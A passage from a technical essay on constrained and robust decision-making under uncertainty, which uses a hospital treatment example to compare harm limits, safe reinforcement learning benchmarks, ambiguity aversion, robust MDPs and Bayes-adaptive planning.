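Expected harm is the same in both versions, so a limit on it can't distinguish them. But over five uses, the probability that three or more patients are harmed is 2.9% in the UNKNOWN version and 0.9% in the KNOWN version.

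A ban on any possible harm rules out the treatment altogether, but a limit on harms in every run can be less severe if the hospital can react to results. Suppose the limit is one harm per run. If the hospital must fix the number of patients in advance, it can treat only one. If it can stop after the first harm, it can use the treatment an average of 6.5 times when p is known to be 0.1.

For long runs, the difference between an average limit and a limit on every run matters most when a run can get stuck. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) compared the two for average cost per step and found that their best policies differ in many problems. In the UNKNOWN version, for example, a limit of 0.1 harms per patient holds on average, but the true rate is 0.2 in half of all long runs. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports a related problem. Under limits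 on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can be time-inconsistent, as with static CVaR. Limits on every run don't have this problem.

### Why ignorance can loosen a limit

In the second row of the table, the limit allows the hospital to treat almost twice as many patients in the UNKNOWN version, even though the hospital knows less. With a known p of 0.1, the chance of any harm is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for four uses and 41% for five. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the chance is ½ × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which is 39.5% for seven uses and 41.6% for eight.

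The cause is the clustering of harms already seen in the totals for ten patients. Under ignorance, more runs have no harm and more have several. A limit on the chance of any harm treats a run with five harms the same as a run with one. The chance of three or more harms is 7.4% for seven uses in the UNKNOWN version, compared with 0.4% for four uses in the KNOWN version.

The effect becomes absurd at a limit of 50%, which allows six uses in the KNOWN version but any number in the UNKNOWN version. The UNKNOWN treatment has an even chance of being harmless, so the chance of harming anyone never reaches 50%. The hospital could treat a thousand patients and stay within the limit, despite an even chance of harming about 200 of them.

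A second oddity is that information can have negative value under such a limit. Suppose the hospital could learn p before it starts, and then applies the 40% limit again. If p = 0, it treats all ten. If p = 0.2, it treats two, since treating three would bring a 49% chance of harm. On average it treats six, fewer than the seven it could treat without knowing p, so a hospital that counts only benefits would prefer not to know. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a similar example in which a sample of information had negative value and perfect information was worth even less.

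Charnes and Cooper (1975) answered Blau, but the argument continued. By 1987, R. Jagannathan had restated the problem with a utility function, so that information no longer had negative value. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* objects that the restated problem is not equivalent to the original, so it doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, also found it difficult to explain the value of information in a problem with a probability limit.

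Part of the puzzle in the treatment example is when the limit applies. If it applies to the whole plan, as judged before the hospital learns p, then the hospital may treat ten patients when p = 0 and seven when p = 0.2, an average of 8.5, so information is valuable again. But the hospital would then treat seven patients while knowing that it has a 79% chance of harming at least one, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% limit. Reapplying the limit after the hospital learns p is the more natural reading, and treating fewer patients isn't much of a loss, because expected harms fall from 0.7 to 0.2.

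Whether the effect is a fault depends on what a second harm adds. If the first collision destroys a drone, later collisions can't happen, so the chance of any collision is the right thing to limit, and clustering does make the drone safer. With patients, every further harm matters, so the hospital should limit a measure that counts every harm. The CVaR limit does this, and it allows fewer uses in the UNKNOWN version. Under that limit, learning p would raise the average number of uses from three to six.

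Limiting the expected number of harms takes less computation. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the chance of at least one harm is never greater than the expected number of harms, so limiting that number to 0.4 guarantees a chance of at most 40%. This limit allows four uses in both versions, and the hospital can apply it with the linear program.

### Learning under a limit

A learning program isn't given the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate reward and cost from its own runs. Two older approaches remain influential. Lagrangian methods adjust λ, the weight on cost, during training, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from 2017, takes small steps and requires each new policy to meet an approximation of the limit. If no policy within the allowed step size does so, CPO ignores reward and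 takes the step that reduces cost the most.

That recovery step can make a program too cautious. Wagner and colleagues describe a rewarding state in which one action is harmful and another is safe. As long as the program sometimes takes the harmful action there, going to that state raises the cost, so CPO never makes the program more likely to go there. The program then misses the reward it could have had by learning the safe action. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each step to achieve only a fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction, usually 75%, which leaves room to improve the reward at the same time.

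They compared it with ten other methods on simulated robots, setting the cost limit to zero. These are some of the results for a robot that has to reach goals among hazards, where the safe reward counts every episode with a violation as 0:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |

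SB-TRPO balances reward and safety reasonably well, but it still exceeds a cost limit of zero in about a third of episodes. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend extra safeguards for anyone deploying such a policy. A Lagrangian method works particularly poorly with a limit of zero, because the measured cost is never below the limit and so the multiplier λ can never fall.

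*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison with a looser standard. It tested seven methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. No method was best overall. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 cases but had the highest reward among safe policies in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty gradually up to a ceiling, had the highest reward among safe policies in eight cases but was safe in only 71%. The comparison also supports the distinction between a penalty and a limit, since a program that simply subtracted costs from rewards was safe in 88% of the easiest tasks and 25% of the hardest.

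Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced PPO-Lagrangian's reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. This is expected from the linear program, because the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit. Each further unit of harm that a designer rules out therefore lowers that reward by at least as much as the one before.

Scores like these depend on the kind of limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits cost at each step, so for a benchmark that limits total cost, it had to convert the budget d into a limit of d(1 − γ) per step. A ranking under one kind of limit may not hold under another, and we can learn little about rare disasters from an average cost below 25.

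### Violations during training

A policy that ends up safe may have done a lot of damage during training. In one task, Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run below a speed limit. All four of the methods they examined closely met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had broken it earlier, and the fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. P3O learned fastest on average across the tasks, but on this one its average excess over the limit during training was larger than the limit itself. Such violations would matter if the policy were trained on real patients instead of in a simulator.

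Some newer methods are designed to stay safe throughout training. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) handle limits on both expected cost and the probability of any violation, and stress that the two are not equivalent. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later one exceeds the limit by no more than a fixed margin. The margin depends on the bias of the program's estimates and on how many runs it collects before each update.

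The number of runs the proof requires is daunting. For an error of ε, a failure probability of δ per update and a policy with k parameters, it is at least

2kB² log(4k/δ) / ε²

where B bounds each component of the gradient estimate. With k = 100,000, B = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, this comes to more than a billion runs per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet all the assumptions of the theory. The method nevertheless worked in practice: policies trained in simulation controlled a real humanoid robot and flew a small drone between waypoints without collisions.

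Knowing how the robot moves helps a great deal in avoiding constraint violations. The method in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept violations close to zero during training, and the paper attributes small violations during fast movement to errors in the robot model. *CAPSULE* (2026) learns an ensemble of models from earlier data and uses their uncertainty to correct risky actions. It had the fewest violations on a hopping robot, while a Lagrangian method earned more reward by breaking the limit.

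### Adding a margin for ignorance

Many programs learn a safety critic, a network that predicts how much harm will follow an action. When data are scarce, its predictions can be too low in dangerous situations, so a conservative critic adds a margin to them.

In the treatment example, the standard deviation of p across models is 0 in the KNOWN version and 0.1 in the UNKNOWN version. Suppose the hospital adds a margin of one standard deviation to its estimate of p. Under the limit of 0.5 expected harms, it can then use the treatment five times in the KNOWN version, where it plans with 0.1, and twice in the UNKNOWN version, where it plans with 0.2. With a margin of five standard deviations, it can't use the treatment at all in the UNKNOWN version, so it never collects the data that could shrink the margin, even if the treatment is harmless.

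Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, describe a similar failure in neural networks. A conservative critic tends to raise its cost estimates everywhere, which blurs the difference between safe and unsafe actions and leaves the policy with little to learn from. To fix this, they scale the margin with the critic's epistemic uncertainty and double it where the predicted cost is above average. They also fill in cost estimates for the most uncertain actions using similar actions with less uncertain estimates.

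On a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, this approach reduced the average cost by nearly 40% compared with a program that had no safety critic. Compared with a program that had a conservative critic, cost was higher (6.0 instead of 5.6) and so was reward (6.4 instead of 5.5), but those differences are small next to the variation in the results. The gain was clearer in the critic's estimates of how cost changes near hazards, which were far more accurate on the one task where Bethell and colleagues measured them. The approach still depends on a good estimate of ignorance, and such estimates often fail simple tests.

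### Limits or risk measures

A limit on harm is easier for a regulator to set and check than a risk measure. The regulator can choose a maximum number of harms without knowing anything about the reward, then check afterwards whether a programme kept to it. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) give a similar reason in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, which is that designers can choose an acceptable cost in advance instead of tuning a penalty by hand. A limit also protects against an exaggerated reward. If somebody overstates the benefit of the treatment tenfold, a policy that maximises a risk measure may accept far more harm, while a limited one still stops at five uses.

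When nobody can state a limit, a program can try to infer one from experts' behavior. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) does this, treating chance and ignorance separately. It accounts for chance by limiting a risk measure of cost, since cautious experts don't act as if only the average cost mattered. It addresses ignorance by generating extra training examples, so that the inferred costs are less wrong in unfamiliar situations. However, a limit inferred this way reflects what experts do, which may not be what patients would accept.

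Sometimes no policy can meet a limit on harm. Suppose untreated patients also suffer harm, each with probability 0.06. Treating nobody then leads to 0.6 expected harms and treating anyone leads to more, so the linear program for a limit of 0.5 has no solution. A risk measure, by contrast, would still rank the policies. One fallback when no policy meets the limit is to minimise harm first, then maximise reward among the equally safe policies. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method does this in finite MDPs. Applied strictly, though, this rule would give up any amount of benefit for a trivial reduction in harm, so whoever sets the limit should also decide what to do in that case.

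The harder objection is that nothing important changes at the limit. A plan with 0.49 expected harms is hardly better than one with 0.51, yet the limit allows the first however small its benefit and forbids the second however large its benefit. Whether a plan meets the limit also depends on what counts as one programme: two wards that treat five patients each can both meet a limit that a single ward with ten patients would break. A limit on expected harm also conflicts with the independence axiom, as we saw in the example of the hospital that tossed a coin before treating ten patients.

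These are good reasons not to treat a limit as a description of what people value, but they are weaker objections to using one as a rule for a program that its designers only partly trust, because such a rule has to be simple enough to check. A limit also combines well with an objective that gives extra weight to bad runs. Markowitz and colleagues trained simulated robots with such an objective and a limit on average cost, and these robots earned more reward at the permitted cost than robots trained on the plain average.

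Reporting λ alongside the limit would expose some of the arbitrariness. If permitting one more harm would produce 10 more benefits in one ward and 500 more in another, moving part of the allowance to the second ward would help more patients without increasing expected harm.

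## Choosing a policy when the model is uncertain

Expected return and a limit on expected harms both treat the KNOWN and UNKNOWN versions of the treatment problem alike. Many people would still rather face the known risk, even for a single patient. If they are right, a designer needs a criterion that treats ignorance differently from chance. In this problem, the hospital must choose in advance between treating all ten patients and treating nobody, so it can't learn p along the way.

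### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), asks the reader to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn I has an unknown mix, and Urn II has 50 of each. The reader names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches.

Most people Ellsberg informally asked didn't care which colour they bet on, but preferred to draw from Urn II for either colour. No probabilities fit these preferences. Preferring Urn II for a bet on red implies that red has a probability below ½ in Urn I, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The shape of a utility function can't explain the pattern, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Economists call this preference for known over unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion, and it is separate from any dislike of variable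 outcomes.

The pattern conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which a choice between two bets should not depend on cases where both pay the same. To show this, Ellsberg puts all 200 balls into one urn, each marked I or II for the urn it came from. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on "red, marked II" (50 balls) than on "red, marked I" (anywhere from 0 to 100). If both bets also pay out on "black, marked I", the bet on the balls marked I wins with exactly 100 balls, and the other wins with anywhere from 50 to 150. The person then switches to the bet on the balls marked I, although both bets changed in the same way.

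A Bayesian would object that only the average probability should count for a single draw. Someone with no reason to expect more red than black in Urn I has a ½ chance of winning from either urn. Likewise, a single patient faces a 0.1 chance of harm in both versions of the treatment problem. Ellsberg reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought people might just need more practice with the axioms. In some of Raiffa's experiments, students could also toss a coin to choose a colour, which gives exactly a ½ chance of winning from Urn I, whatever the mix.

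Tossing a coin works for urns only because the bets on red and black offset each other. The hospital has no action with a positive expected return when the treatment is dangerous. If it tosses a coin between treating all ten patients and treating nobody, its expected return is 5 if p = 0 and −3 if p = 0.2, so the coin only halves the expected gain and the expected loss from treating everyone.

### Maximin expected utility

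Ellsberg describes the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and thinks a simple decision rule can describe it. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave such a rule a foundation in axioms. The person has a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions, and values an option f at

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

This is maximin expected utility: the person picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the usual conditions of a complete and transitive ranking, continuity and monotonicity, and replace the independence axiom with two others:

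- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same constant outcome, in the same proportions, can't reverse their order.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

They prove that preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if they have the maximin form. Raiffa's coin illustrates uncertainty aversion. If C contains every possible mix of balls, the lowest chance of winning a bet on either colour from Urn I is 0, but letting a coin flip pick the colour raises it to ½. Mixing a bet with a constant outcome can't offset uncertainty in this way, so the independence axiom still holds for those mixtures.

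The set C comes from the person's preferences, so it reflects their attitude to ambiguity as well as their evidence. Someone mildly averse to ambiguity might act as if Urn I had between 40 and 60 red balls.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the maximin rule with a stricter one. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f is at least as good under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if f's lowest expected value across the set is higher than g's. Treating ten patients is worth 10 if p = 0 and −6 if p = 0.2, so neither treating nor refusing is better under the stricter rule. The maximin rule favours refusing. A Bayesian would decide by assigning probabilities to the two values of p.

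### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP applies the worst-case idea to decisions in sequence. It replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every model the designer still considers possible, and asks for the policy that attains

max over policies π of min over models P in 𝒫 of E[G | π, P]

According to *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021), researchers had studied versions of this problem since at least 1973, but Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a more complete theory in 2005. Their central result is a worst-case Bellman equation:

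V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where the minimum is over the distributions p that 𝒫 allows for state s and action a. One can picture nature as an opponent who sees the chosen action and then picks the least favourable probabilities. With γ below 1, the equation has a single solution, and applying it repeatedly to any starting guess converges to that solution.

In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to a good state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. In the worst case, the probability of reaching the good state is 0.6, not 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and the second can't exceed 0.4.

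The inner minimum makes each step slower to compute. For a stock-keeping problem with 200 states and actions, Petrik reports 0.04 seconds for one round of the ordinary Bellman equation and 1.1 minutes for the robust version with a general-purpose solver. A specialised algorithm cuts that to 0.6 seconds.

### Why worst cases must be independent

The worst-case equation is valid only if 𝒫 is rectangular, which means that nature can choose the probabilities in each state without regard to its choices in other states. Grand-Clément explains that, for a fixed policy, nature faces an MDP of its own, whose actions are the transition probabilities and whose rewards are the decision-maker's with the sign reversed. The Bellman equation solves an MDP because any action in one state can be combined with any action in another, so nature's choices must also be free to combine across states.

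Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Grand-Clément proves that a fast method would also decide whether a route through a network can visit every point once and return to its start, which is another NP-hard problem.

Rectangular sets come in two kinds. In an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it makes one choice per state that covers all the actions there. This difference determines whether choosing an action by coin toss can help. Suppose a bet on red succeeds with probability p and a bet on black with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Under the s-rectangular set, a coin toss guarantees a ½ chance of success. An sa-rectangular set would allow both bets to fail for certain, so tossing a coin would not help.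 *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes that if an s-rectangular set is also compact and convex, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise.

Rectangularity can exaggerate danger by combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose that five of the ten patients carry a gene variant. The hospital knows that the treatment harms 20% of one group and nobody in the other, but not which group is which. Treating all ten has an expected return of 2 either way, with 5 from the group that isn't at risk and −3 from the other. A rectangular set also includes the case where both groups face a 20% risk, so the worst case is −6 and the hospital refuses a plan whose expected return is 2 under every model it believes possible.

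In the UNKNOWN version, the assumption doesn't change the worst case. Even if p could differ between patients, the worst case would be p = 0.2 for every patient, which still gives −6. So a designer should check whether the worst cases in different states can occur together before accepting or rejecting a robust policy.

Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) offers a compromise called r-rectangularity, in which the transitions in many states can depend on the same few unknown factors, and only the factors have to vary independently. They give an efficient algorithm for it, but the worst-case Bellman equation then holds only under further assumptions, such as rewards that don't depend on the next state.

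### Averages, percentiles and tails over models

A designer who can put probabilities on the models doesn't have to look only at the worst one. For a fixed policy, each model M gives an expected return m(M), and a risk measure can turn the distribution of m(M) into one number. Petrik calls this approach soft-robust. Researchers have studied several versions:

- A multi-model MDP maximises the mean of m(M).
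- Percentile optimisation, from Delage and Mannor (2010), maximises the VaR of m(M). At α = 10%, it finds the highest expected return that the policy reaches with 90% probability over the models.
- Other methods maximise the CVaR of m(M), or a weighted average of its mean and CVaR.

The table applies them to ten committed uses of the treatment. The last column is for a hospital that gives probability 0.8 to p = 0.05 and 0.2 to p = 0.3. These probabilities give p the same mean and standard deviation as in the UNKNOWN version.

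| Criterion over models | UNKNOWN | p = 0.05 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 10 | 6 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| VaR, α = 25% | −6 | 6 |
| CVaR, α = 25% | −6 | −10 |
| VaR or CVaR, α = 10% | −6 | −14 |
| Worst case | −6 | −14 |

Maximizing the mean favors treatment in both columns, while maximizing the worst case favors refusing it. In the last column, VaR at 25% favors treatment because the bad model has only a 20% probability, but CVaR favors refusing it. In the UNKNOWN version, CVaR over models is 10 − 8/α when α is at least 50%, so it favors treatment only when α is 80% or higher. A weighted average of the mean and CVaR at 10% favors treatment as long as CVaR has no more than a quarter of the weight.

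The KNOWN version has only one model, with an expected return of 2, so all these criteria lead to accepting. They account for ignorance but not chance, so a hospital worried about both needs a criterion that also accounts for chance.

### Where ordinary dynamic programming still works

Robust MDPs with rectangular sets have a Bellman equation. Researchers have looked for one for the other criteria without much success, and Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove why in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. In their framework, the transition function P is itself random with a known distribution, and the objective is

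max over policies π of ρ( E[G | π, P] )

The inner expectation averages over chance within one model, and the risk measure ρ then applies to the uncertainty about the model. The problem is a robust MDP if ρ is the worst case, a multi-model MDP if ρ is the mean, and percentile optimisation if ρ is VaR.

In this framework, an uncertain model is either fixed, meaning it is drawn once and kept for the whole run, or redrawn, meaning a new one is drawn independently at each step.

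For ordinary dynamic programming to work, the value of a policy must satisfy a Bellman equation over the original states, with ρ in place of the average over models:

V(s) = ρ( r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) )

(This form is for a policy that doesn't randomise.) Benyamine and colleagues give one condition for evaluating every policy that depends only on the current state, and another for finding the best policy. Both must hold in every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, unknown transitions that are independent across states, and a convex set of possible models. If a monotone and translation-invariant ρ meets both conditions, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state, and the standard algorithms find it.

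The main theorem covers risk measures that are monotone, not constant, and law-invariant, which means that they depend only on the probabilities of the returns. For these measures the two conditions are equivalent, and the only measures that meet them are:

| | Worst case | Best case | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | yes | yes | no |
| Redrawn model | yes | yes | yes |

A companion theorem replaces monotonicity with a continuity condition that the worst-case and best-case measures don't satisfy. Under this condition, the mean is the only measure that works, and it works only when the model is redrawn rather than fixed.

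The proof starts with one small MDP in which the Bellman equation requires ρ to leave constants unchanged, double when returns double, and be additive over independent returns. CVaR is not additive, and the entropic measure does not double. An earlier theorem in statistics shows that any monotone measure that is additive over independent returns is a weighted mixture of entropic measures, including risk-seeking ones. The doubling property leaves only mixtures of the worst case, the mean and the best case. The last step compares products of independent returns to rule out any mixture of two or more of these.

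A two-state example shows why the mean fails when the model is fixed. In the state Start, the program earns 1 per step. It stays there with probability X and otherwise moves to End, where it earns nothing more. X is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, there is only one action, and γ = ½. For a given X, the expected return is 1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + … = 1/(1 − X/2). Averaging over X gives the true value of Start:

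V = E[1/(1 − X/2)] = 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386

Putting this value into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives

1 + ½ × E[X] × V = 1 + (log 2)/2 ≈ 1.347

The two sides differ because staying in Start is evidence that X is high. After one stay, the average of X rises from ½ to ⅔, but the equation still uses ½. If X were redrawn at every step, past stays would reveal nothing about the next step. The true value would be 4/3, and the equation would hold, since 1 + ¼ × 4/3 = 4/3. The equation also holds for the worst case (X = 0, with a value of 1) and the best case (X = 1, with a value of 2).

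Percentiles pass this test because the return always rises with X, so the median return is the return at the median X. They fail when a value depends on several independent unknowns. For example, the 10th percentile of X is 0.1, but the 10th percentile of the average of two independent copies of X is about 0.22.

The theorem rules out a method of solution for these criteria, not the criteria themselves. Benyamine and colleagues point to several other routes:

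- Adding information to the state, which already works for static CVaR when the model is known.
- Giving up law-invariance by using nested risk measures.
- Improving the objective directly by gradient steps, although the best policy may need memory.
- Tracking several measures together, where none of them would be enough alone.

None of these is sure to be fast. For a fixed model, finding the best policy is NP-hard for percentiles, and also for the mean, even with just two equally likely models. For CVaR and the entropic measure, the difficulty is unknown. A small problem may not need these methods, as when the hospital only has to compare treating everyone with treating nobody.

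### Fixed or redrawn

If p were redrawn for every patient, with 0 and 0.2 equally likely each time, each patient would have an independent 0.1 chance of harm, as in the KNOWN version. Although p would still vary, the uncertainty would count as chance because earlier results would not help predict the next draw.

The facts determine which description is right. An undiscovered side effect of the drug stays the same from patient to patient, while contamination that strikes single doses at random varies.

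The worst case is −6 whether p is fixed or redrawn for each patient, even though the probability that p = 0.2 for all ten patients is ½ in the first version and 1 in 1,024 in the second. More generally, Benyamine and colleagues cite a proof that, for convex, compact and s-rectangular sets, the robust problem has the same value whether or not the model can change during the run.

Redrawing p does change the percentiles. The hospital can then apply VaR to the expected return given all ten draws. At α = 10%, this VaR is −1.2, compared with −6 when p is fixed. With 1,000 patients, it is 168, compared with −600.

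Assuming that the model is redrawn when it is actually fixed understates the risk, because it treats ignorance as if it averaged out. This error is dangerous for a risk-averse hospital. A designer may still make the assumption for convenience, because the mean return can be optimized efficiently if the model is redrawn but not, in general, if it is fixed.

### Sizing the uncertainty set from data

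In applications, the uncertainty set usually contains every model within some distance of the estimated one. The distance can be, for example, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities or the relative entropy. The designer has to choose the maximum distance.

A common approach is to make the set large enough to contain the true model with, say, 95% probability over the random data. Grand-Clément gives the resulting guarantee that, with at least the same probability, the robust policy's true expected return is no lower than its computed worst case. This holds because the worst case is taken over every model in the set, including the true model whenever the set contains it.

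For the treatment, the set is a range of values for p, and the hospital accepts if the upper end is at most 12.5%, where the expected return is zero. If nobody in the records suffered harm, 23 records are enough to accept with 95% confidence, since 0.875²³ is just below 0.05. If 10% of the patients suffered harm, the hospital needs about 390 records. With only 100 records and the same rate of harm, the upper end is about 15%, the worst-case expected return for ten patients is about −2, and the hospital refuses. This set shrinks as evidence accumulates, unlike the risk envelope of CVaR.

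With several unknowns, rectangular sets become much too large. Suppose a hospital has ten patients, each from a different group, and an independent estimate of each group's expected return, with standard error s. If each range holds with 95% confidence, all ten hold together only 60% of the time. For all ten to hold with 95% confidence, each needs about 99.5% confidence, or a margin of 2.58s. In the worst case, all ten returns are at their lower limits, and the total is 25.8s below its estimate. But independent errors partly cancel, so 95% confidence in the total requires a margin of only 5.2s, about a fifth as large.

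Percentile optimisation avoids this waste because it uses the total return directly. If the uncertainty set has a posterior probability of at least 1 − α, the worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on the VaR over models at level α. A robust MDP is therefore a conservative substitute for a percentile criterion, and it usually takes far less computation.

Coverage also depends on how relevant the data are. If the earlier patients were younger and healthier than the next ten, a 95% set can miss the true p far more than 5% of the time.

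### Whether the worst case is too cautious

The usual complaint about worst-case criteria is that they ignore how likely the worst case is. If p = 0.2 had a probability of only 1%, treating ten patients would return 9.84 on average, but the worst case would still be −6, so the hospital would still refuse to treat them.

The designer chooses the set of models and can reduce excess caution by leaving out those that the data make very unlikely. Some of the excess caution also comes from rectangularity. The designer can measure that part by drawing complete models from the posterior and evaluating the finished policy on each.

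A better answer goes back to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who take the minimum over a set of probability distributions, each of which can divide its weight among several models. Let w be the probability that p = 0.2. Treating ten patients has an average return of 10 − 16w, which is positive if w is below 62.5%. If the hospital's experts give values of w between 30% and 60%, the lowest average is 0.4, so even a maximin hospital accepts. Distributionally robust MDPs, which Xu and Mannor introduced in 2012, extend this idea to sequences of decisions. Robust MDPs are one extreme, where every possible weighting of the models in the set is allowed, and multi-model MDPs are the other, where there is only one weighting.

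Judging only by the worst case also ignores benefits that the hospital gives up. Refusing forgoes a gain of 10 if p = 0, while treating loses 6 if p = 0.2, so a hospital that wanted to minimise its largest regret would treat.

Defenders of the worst-case criterion can reply that an average is only as reliable as its weights. The average favours treatment at w = 60% but not at w = 65%, and it is hard to see what evidence about a new drug could distinguish those values. This reply seems right when nobody can defend the weights, but it is weak when they come from relevant data, such as the records of similar drugs.

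The Bayesians have the better case about a single patient when the weights are well founded, because the chance of harm is then 0.1 on any view. For ten patients, a hospital may not need ambiguity aversion to disfavor the UNKNOWN version, because ordinary risk aversion about the total can count against it, as it did for the hospital that gives double weight to a negative total.

That leaves maximin for cases where experts dispute the weights. In those cases, the break-even value of w, 62.5%, is more useful than a single recommendation. If every expert puts w well below 62.5%, the hospital can treat without settling their disagreement. If their estimates range from 40% to 80%, a few more patient records would probably help more than a better criterion.

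## Learning while acting: trying, asking and deferring

A hospital that must fix its whole plan in advance cannot reduce its ignorance of p. Usually, though, it can try the treatment and watch what happens, ask someone who knows more, or hold off. These options help it deal with its ignorance of p but not with chance.

### Stopping after the first harm

Suppose the hospital treats its ten patients one at a time, sees each result before the next use, and stops after the first harm. In the UNKNOWN version, a harm proves that p = 0.2, so each further use would have an expected return of −0.6 and stopping is right. If p = 0, nobody is harmed and the return is 10. If p = 0.2, the expected number of uses is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = 4.46, for an expected return of −2.68. Averaging the two cases gives an overall expected return of 3.66.

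In the KNOWN version, the same rule allows 6.51 uses on average. Each is worth 0.2, so the expected return is 1.30. Here a harm is only bad luck, and stopping deprives later patients of a treatment that is still worthwhile on average.

| Expected return | KNOWN | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all ten regardless of results | 2 | 2 |
| Treat until the first harm | 1.30 | 3.66 |
| Find out p first, then decide | 2 | 5 |

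The first patient's chance of harm is 0.1 in both versions. If that patient is harmed, the hospital should carry on when the risk comes from chance and stop when it comes from ignorance. Even a hospital that cares only about expected return loses 1.66 if it mistakes ignorance for chance, and 0.70 if it mistakes chance for ignorance.

### The posterior as part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP turns this reasoning into a general method. Its state is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the current posterior, which gives each candidate model M a probability b(M). The chance of moving to s′ is an average over the models:

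P(s′ | s, a, b) = Σ b(M) P(s′ | s, a, M)

After the move, Bayes' rule gives the new posterior b′:

b′(M) = b(M) P(s′ | s, a, M) / P(s′ | s, a, b)

The Bellman equation then applies to the pairs:

Vₜ(s, b) = maxₐ [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) Vₜ₊₁(s′, b′) ]

where r(s, a, b) is the average reward under the posterior. Because b′ appears on the right, the plan takes into account what each action would reveal. Updating b also cures the failure of ordinary dynamic programming when the model is fixed but unknown.

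In the treatment problem, the posterior is a single number w, the probability that p = 0.2. With two patients left and w = ½, the first use is worth 0.2. If it causes harm, w rises to 1 and the hospital stops. If it doesn't, w falls to 0.44 and the next use is worth 0.29. The total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.29 = 0.46, compared with 0.4 for treating both patients regardless of the first outcome. Working backward from the last patient in the same way gives 3.66 for ten patients, the most any policy can achieve.

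Exact solutions are rarely feasible for larger problems. An MDP with 10 states and 2 actions has 200 transition counts, and after 100 steps there are up to about 10⁸¹ possible combinations of counts. *EUBRL* notes that the planner also has to recalculate the posterior for every new state it considers. A common shortcut is to plan with the mean MDP, holding the posterior fixed during planning and updating it only between plans.

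### What information is worth

The value of information is how much it raises expected return. In the UNKNOWN version, being able to react to results raises expected return from 2 to 3.66, a gain of 1.66. Finding out p before starting raises it to 5, which is a gain of 3 for a hospital that would otherwise commit to all ten uses, but only 1.34 for one that can stop.

Being able to stop therefore partly replaces advance research. Five records of patients treated elsewhere were worth about 2.0 to the hospital that had to commit, but they are worth only 0.9 to the hospital that can stop, which should therefore no longer buy them at a price of 1.

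Learning can also justify a trial whose own expected return is negative. Treating until the first harm has an expected return of 10 − 12.68w, which is positive if w is below 79%, whereas a single use is worthwhile only if w is below 62.5%. At w = 70%, the first use has an expected return of −0.12, but the whole programme's is about 1.1. The first patient bears that expected loss mostly for the benefit of later patients, so the hospital needs more than a calculation to justify the first use.

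### Exploring because of ignorance

A program that plans with the mean MDP would refuse at w = 70%, because it ignores what the first result would reveal. The hospital would then never learn that the treatment was harmless. Programs that plan this way need some other reason to explore, and most methods base it on epistemic uncertainty.

Optimistic methods add a bonus to the estimated reward of poorly understood actions, or act as if the most favourable plausible model were true. In the treatment problem, an optimistic hospital would assume that p = 0 until the first harm. Acting on that assumption happens to be the best policy at w = ½, but the hospital would do so even at w = 99%, where the policy has an expected loss of about 2.6.

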